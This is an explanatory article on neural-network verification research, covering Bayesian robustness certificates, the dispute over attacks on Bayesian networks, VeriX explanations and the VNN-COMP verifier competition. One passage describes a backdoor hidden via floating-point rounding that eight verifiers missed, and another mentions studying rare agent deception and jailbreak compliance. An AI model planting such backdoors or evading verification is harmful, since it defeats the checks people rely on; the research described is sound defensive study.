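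These regions were tiny. For networks with two hidden layers, each pixel could change by 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, one grey level, the smallest change a digital image can record, is about 0.004, so the permitted change was about a quarter of a grey level. For networks with one hidden layer, each pixel could change by 0.025, or about six grey levels.

The number of weights is part of the difficulty. When the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its intervals. For one box to contain a million weights with 90% probability, each interval has to extend more than five standard deviations on either side of its weight's mean. Bound propagation must then prove that every network in this large box is safe.

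A certificate is also limited to the approximate posterior from variational inference, which may differ from the true one. P_safe describes single networks drawn from that posterior, whereas a Bayesian network usually predicts by averaging over many. The researchers connect the two. If 90% of the probability is on networks that give the right class a score of at least 0.6 throughout the region, and scores cannot be negative, its average score is at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 everywhere in the region. If the scores also add up to 1, the averaged prediction is safe too.

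### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks without special training?

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti, Patane, Wicker and colleagues (2020) argued that averaging over the posterior can itself protect a network from gradient-based attacks, which follow the slope of the network's error. FGSM takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller ones.

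Their argument relies on realistic images occupying a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A network that fits the data perfectly has no error anywhere on this surface, so any slope in its error must point off the surface, where the data do not determine what the network does. For any such network whose error slopes one way, another fits the data equally well and has an error that slopes the opposite way. If the posterior gives both networks the same weight, the slopes cancel and the attacker has no direction to follow.

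The theorem assumes unlimited data, an infinitely wide and fully trained network, the exact posterior and a prior that favours no particular weights. Carbone and colleagues acknowledged having no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to these conditions. The conclusion is also weaker than local robustness, because adversarial examples may still exist close to the image even if the slope at the image doesn't lead to them.

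The same six authors returned to the proof in a longer paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), where they describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture. They had shown that a network with the opposite slope exists, but cancellation also requires the posterior to give both networks equal weight.

 

The new proof uses Gaussian processes and assumes that the images lie in a linear subspace, a flat surface. The mean prediction at x is a sum of terms cᵢ g(x · xᵢ), one for each training image xᵢ. Its slope in a direction v is the sum of cᵢ g′(x · xᵢ)(v · xᵢ). If v is perpendicular to the subspace, v · xᵢ is zero for every training image, so the slope is zero.

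This proof works for any amount of data, but real images do not lie on a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately if the surface is nearly flat around each image. The slope is also zero only on the surface, so an attack that starts slightly off it may still have a slope to follow.

In 2020, the researchers let each pixel change by 0.1 and reported that an HMC-trained network classified 97% of MNIST images correctly under PGD attack, but only 85% under random changes of the same size. PGD therefore missed errors that random noise caused, so its failure to find more was poor evidence that the network was robust.

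Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three problems in the code. The attack averaged the slopes of the individual networks, but it would have been stronger if it had used the slope of the error of their averaged prediction. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which turned many slopes into zero. The code also applied softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into about 23%, which distorts the slope that the attack follows.

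The table shows the percentage of MNIST images classified correctly, as first reported and after Feng and colleagues corrected the code.

| Training method | Unaltered images, re-run | FGSM, reported | FGSM, re-run | PGD, reported | PGD, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The re-run used 40 steps of PGD rather than the original 15, so the errors may not explain the whole drop in the last column. Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods and found them no more robust than ordinary ones. Those tests allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, but smaller changes led to the same conclusion. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains how real networks behave, but not the theorem itself.

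The longer paper by Bortolussi and colleagues has more modest results, on smaller networks. With changes of 0.1, PGD failed on 86% of MNIST images for HMC, 51% for variational inference and 33% for an ordinary network. HMC was less accurate on unaltered images, at 91% compared with 98% for the ordinary network. The attacks still averaged the slopes of individual networks, so they are open to the same objection. But the researchers added an attack that estimates the slopes from the network's outputs, and the Bayesian networks resisted it better than ordinary ones did.

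For practical purposes, Feng and colleagues have the stronger case, because a successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable, while a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak. Their results are also evidence against using uncertainty to detect altered images. They mixed altered and unaltered MNIST images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and used a score on which random rejection would get 50%. Under an attack aimed at both the prediction and the uncertainty, three of the four Bayesian methods scored below 28%, although HMC still scored 60%.

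The certificates for P_safe still hold, because they do not depend on any attack failing. But they cover changes of only 0.001 to 0.025, far smaller than the changes of 0.1 to 0.3 in the dispute, so they cannot establish the broader claim.

### Later work

The three kept publishing together after their doctorates. By the time of the longer paper on attacks, Laurenti had moved to Delft University of Technology and Patane to Trinity College Dublin, while Wicker was still at Oxford.

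Their 2021 paper with Kwiatkowska and others, *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, is one of the methods that add robustness constraints or penalties during training instead of checking the network afterwards. For systems that act over time, CORDIS lists a 2021 paper on certifying iterative predictions and a 2024 journal article on "reach-avoid" properties, which require a system to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. All three also co-wrote a 2022 paper on guarantees of individual fairness, the requirement that a network treat similar people similarly.

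Other groups have also worked on the search for safe weights. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) expand the boxes iteratively and use the network's gradient to guide the search. Their bounds were up to 40% tighter than the previous best on benchmarks including MNIST and CIFAR-10.

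## What did Huang, Ruan, Wu and La Malfa do next, and how far did the group shape the field?

Huang moved from Oxford to the University of Liverpool, where he is a professor of computer science and runs a laboratory for trustworthy autonomous systems. On his university page, he divides his research into four stages, each intended to address the limits of the one before. The first was exact verification, beginning with DLV. He calls exact verification the "gold standard", but says it is NP-hard and "doesn't scale to production networks".

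### Huang's move from proofs to statistics

In the second stage, Huang worked on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which put an upper limit on how often a trained network will be wrong on new data. These bounds treat the weights as random, and they get looser the further training moves the weights' distribution from its starting point. Huang and his colleagues tightened them by accounting for how similar the weights of different neurons are, but he describes the results as "still loose for large models". A very loose bound may allow an error rate of 100%, which makes it useless. Even a tight bound describes an average over many inputs and proves nothing about a particular image.

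Huang calls the third stage, statistical guarantees, "the practical sweet spot". One of its two main methods, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, the vote provably stays the same for any image within a straight-line distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, that distance is about 0.64. The method only has to run the network, so it works on networks far too large for an exact verifier. But the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because p is estimated from a sample.

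The other method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels instead of one. The user measures the network's errors on labelled examples kept out of training, then makes each set just large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee is much weaker than local robustness, because the probability is an average over inputs that resemble those examples, and an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

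The fourth stage is the safety of generative AI. The Alignment Project, a funding programme led by the UK AI Security Institute, supports Huang's work on estimating how often AI agents fail in rare ways, such as deceiving people or complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary testing is poor at this because an agent that fails once in a million conversations still has a 37% chance of showing no failure in a million tests. Rare-event methods often break a failure into likelier steps and multiply their probabilities, so that six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give one in a million. For deception, the hard part may be deciding what counts as a step.

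Huang also coordinates RobustifAI, a European project to make generative AI more robust. It runs from 2025 to 2028 with a budget of 9.3 million euros and 18 partners, including Siemens, Thales and the Hebrew University group of Guy Katz, first author of Reluplex. The project will test its methods on self-driving vehicles, robots that care for patients and cybersecurity centres.

Huang lists scale among several problems with verification in the lecture slides *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*. He also objects that verifiers mostly check robustness, and that they handle only fixed values although most machine learning problems are statistical. He adds that experts may be unable to write a complete specification.

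### Ruan and geometric changes

After leaving Oxford, Ruan supervised doctoral research at Lancaster University and continued to work with Huang. One of his Lancaster students, Ronghui Mu, later joined Huang's laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher and is now a lecturer at Exeter. Huang, Ruan and Gaojie Jin also wrote the Springer textbook *Machine Learning Safety*, according to Huang's laboratory, the Trustworthy ACPS Lab.

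DeepGO's main weakness is that its running time grows steeply with the number of inputs that vary. Ruan and Huang's GeoRobust, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, gets around this by searching over the settings of geometric transformations instead of over pixels. Rotating a photograph, for example, can change almost every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the whole change. GeoRobust rescales each setting to run from 0 to 1, then repeatedly divides the space of settings to find the most damaging combination.

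This makes large image networks feasible to check, and a tilted sign is a more realistic threat than a carefully chosen pattern of pixel changes. But the result covers only the transformations the user listed. As with DeepGO, a proof also needs a limit on how fast the output can change.

### La Malfa and the meaning of a small change in text

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way an image can, but language classifiers first turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020), La Malfa, Wu, Laurenti and others measured the maximal safe radius in this space. They found upper bounds by using Monte Carlo tree search, as DeepGame had, to look for word substitutions that change the label. They computed lower bounds by bound propagation.

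The meaning of the radius depends on the embedding. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences, so an ordinary embedding may place them close together, even though a classifier should change its answer when one replaces the other. La Malfa and his co-authors therefore also tested "counter-fitted" embeddings, which move synonyms closer together and opposites further apart.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska then questioned how robustness was defined in *The King is Naked* (2021), presented at AAAI in 2022. They wrote that most researchers on language had adopted a narrow notion of robustness, in which a model's answer must stay the same after minor changes to a text. A classifier can label "the film was good" correctly with every synonym swapped in and still misread "the film was anything but good". They argued for semantic robustness, which requires a model to handle linguistic phenomena such as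 negation or sarcasm correctly even when the wording changes a lot.

Their objection is convincing, and it applies to La Malfa's own earlier measure. But semantic robustness is much harder to prove. Nobody can describe all the ways of being sarcastic as a region around one sentence, so researchers have to generate examples and test them, which leaves the gaps that verification was supposed to close.

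### Wu's explanations with a proof

Wu is a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with Clark Barrett, who co-wrote Reluplex. Unlike Huang, she kept to exact verification, but used it to explain a network's decisions. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a method for finding a small set of pixels that is enough to determine the network's answer. If those pixels stay as they are and every other pixel changes by at most ε, the answer provably stays the same. If the set is empty, the network is locally robust at that image.

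VeriX's definition closely follows one that La Malfa, Kwiatkowska and others published for text in 2021. Their experiments allowed each word to be replaced only by one of a limited number of neighbours, whereas VeriX covers infinitely many pixel values.

VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an input of nine features:

1. VeriX lets feature 1 vary and asks a verifier whether the answer can change. It can't, so feature 1 is irrelevant.
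2. Features 2 and 3 join it in turn, and the answer still can't change when all three vary together.
3. When feature 4 varies as well, the verifier finds a counterexample. Feature 4 goes into the explanation and stays fixed from then on.
4. The process continues to feature 9 and leaves features 4, 5 and 8 as the explanation.

Each feature in the explanation comes with a counterexample that shows why it matters. No feature can be dropped from the final set, but checking the features in a different order might give a smaller set. VeriX therefore starts with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least.

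In a blog post also called *VeriX*, Wu (2024) shows the explanation for a network's classification of a handwritten 2. It includes white pixels from the digit and black pixels from the background, which are needed to rule out a 0 or a 3.

Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors and LIME, two popular explanation methods that offer no proof. The table gives averages per image.

| Method | Digits: pixels in explanation | Digits: seconds | Traffic signs: pixels in explanation | Traffic signs: seconds |
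|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 | 174.8 | 357.0 | 853.9 |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13.5 | 557.7 | 26.2 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9.0 | 452.9 | 7.9 |

VeriX gave the smallest explanations but took far longer, since it needs a separate proof attempt for each pixel. The size of its explanations also depends on ε, which was 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs. A smaller ε makes more pixels irrelevant, and at 1% the explanation for one image of a 0 was empty.

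The researchers also tested Anchors by overlaying each of its explanations on 1,000 other images from the same collection. The network gave the same answer every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations. This shows that Anchors is unreliable, but it doesn't show that VeriX would pass the same test, because replacing the background is a much bigger change than VeriX's guarantee covers.

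Wu presented the follow-up at AAAI in 2026. The new version, VeriX+, checks pixels in batches and uses bound propagation to choose a better order. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that paper, reports that the average time for one digit network fell from 439 to 42 seconds. For one traffic-sign network, the explanations shrank from 569 to 355 pixels.

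They also found that explanations tended to be larger when the network was wrong. For another digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for right answers and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing in both cases. But the method takes tens of seconds or more per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

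VeriX makes its checks with Marabou, which began as a from-scratch re-implementation of Reluplex, DLV's main rival. Wu, who co-authored DLV, also co-authored *Marabou 2.0* (2024), a 17-author paper that describes the current version.

### How today's leading verifiers work

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools, none of them from Oxford or Liverpool. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by combining bound propagation with branch-and-bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones whenever the bounds are too loose.

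For example, a network might compute y = ReLU(x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1, with the requirement that y is never negative. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and x/2 is at most 0.5, so simple bounds only show that y is at least −0.5, and the verifier has to return "unknown". It then splits the problem at x = 0. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is −x/2, and when x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and y is x/2. Neither is ever negative in its half, so the property holds.

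α,β-CROWN could prove this case without splitting. ReLU(x) is never below αx for any α between 0 and 1, and with α = ½ this gives y ≥ 0 immediately. The "α" part of the tool searches for good slopes of this kind, and the "β" part carries the conditions from each split into the bounds. Graphics processors handle many subproblems at once. None of this derives from DLV's grid or DeepGame's search.

The competition report's reference list contains 144 works, including Reluplex, but none has Kwiatkowska or any of the seven as an author. Such a report mainly cites current tools and benchmarks, so the list is good evidence of which methods people use now, but not of who influenced the field early on.

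Vibecheck came second, with 97% of the winner's points. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The problems also support Huang's verdict on scale. The largest network is still VGG16, which Huang and colleagues had tested with DLV in 2016. The two image transformers, which are the same type of network as those behind today's chatbots, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. In one benchmark of networks trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems. One of those networks classified 57% of its test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35%.

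Verification tools have improved a lot on small networks. Three tools solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days.

Another benchmark, safeNLP, covers sentences. Its creators rewrote each sentence in ways that keep its meaning, including whole-sentence paraphrases, and drew a box around the resulting embeddings. This goes beyond word substitution, as La Malfa had wanted. But the verifier checks only a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produced the embeddings.

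### When a proof does not match the running network

Even good verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool with a late bug. These counts may be too low, because a false "safe" verdict usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want to require a proof with every "safe" verdict, so that a separate program can check it.

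A correct proof about a neural network may still not hold for the network as a computer runs it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyse a network with exact numbers, while computers round them. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0, because the computer cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, but with 64-bit numbers it comes to 1. The order of additions also matters, and it can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of images processed together.

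The researchers hid a neuron in a digit classifier that performs such a sum, and used the neuron's output to trigger a backdoor. The network's accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. They tried eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. All eight missed both this backdoor and another that depended on the order of additions.

The result matters to anyone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. It does not mean that ordinary verified networks are about to fail, because someone has to plant such a backdoor. Running the network instead of modelling it, as DeepGO does, would help only if the test used the same hardware and software as the finished product. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and precision of every operation and verifying that exact version, but they have not built a verifier that does so.

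### Citations, teaching and standards

The group's influence is easier to find outside the competition. Huang's publications had received over 8,800 citations by April 2026, although that total includes his work on logic, medical imaging and other subjects. The textbook had been accessed over 61,000 times by then, which suggests wide use but doesn't measure how many people read it. Huang has also co-written surveys on the safety of deep networks, large language models and diffusion models, which generate images.

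He has co-chaired two series of AI safety workshops, at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences, every year since 2019. He contributes to a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE on AI in aviation, where verification could become part of how regulators approve aircraft. Former members of his Liverpool group now work at universities including Imperial College London, Manchester, Southampton and Warwick.

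Other researchers are also building on the work on explanations. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) cites VeriX, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) cites both VeriX and its successor. Both papers are about explanations that come with a proof. In this area, researchers still use an idea from Kwiatkowska's group, the bounded changes that La Malfa and his co-authors introduced for text.
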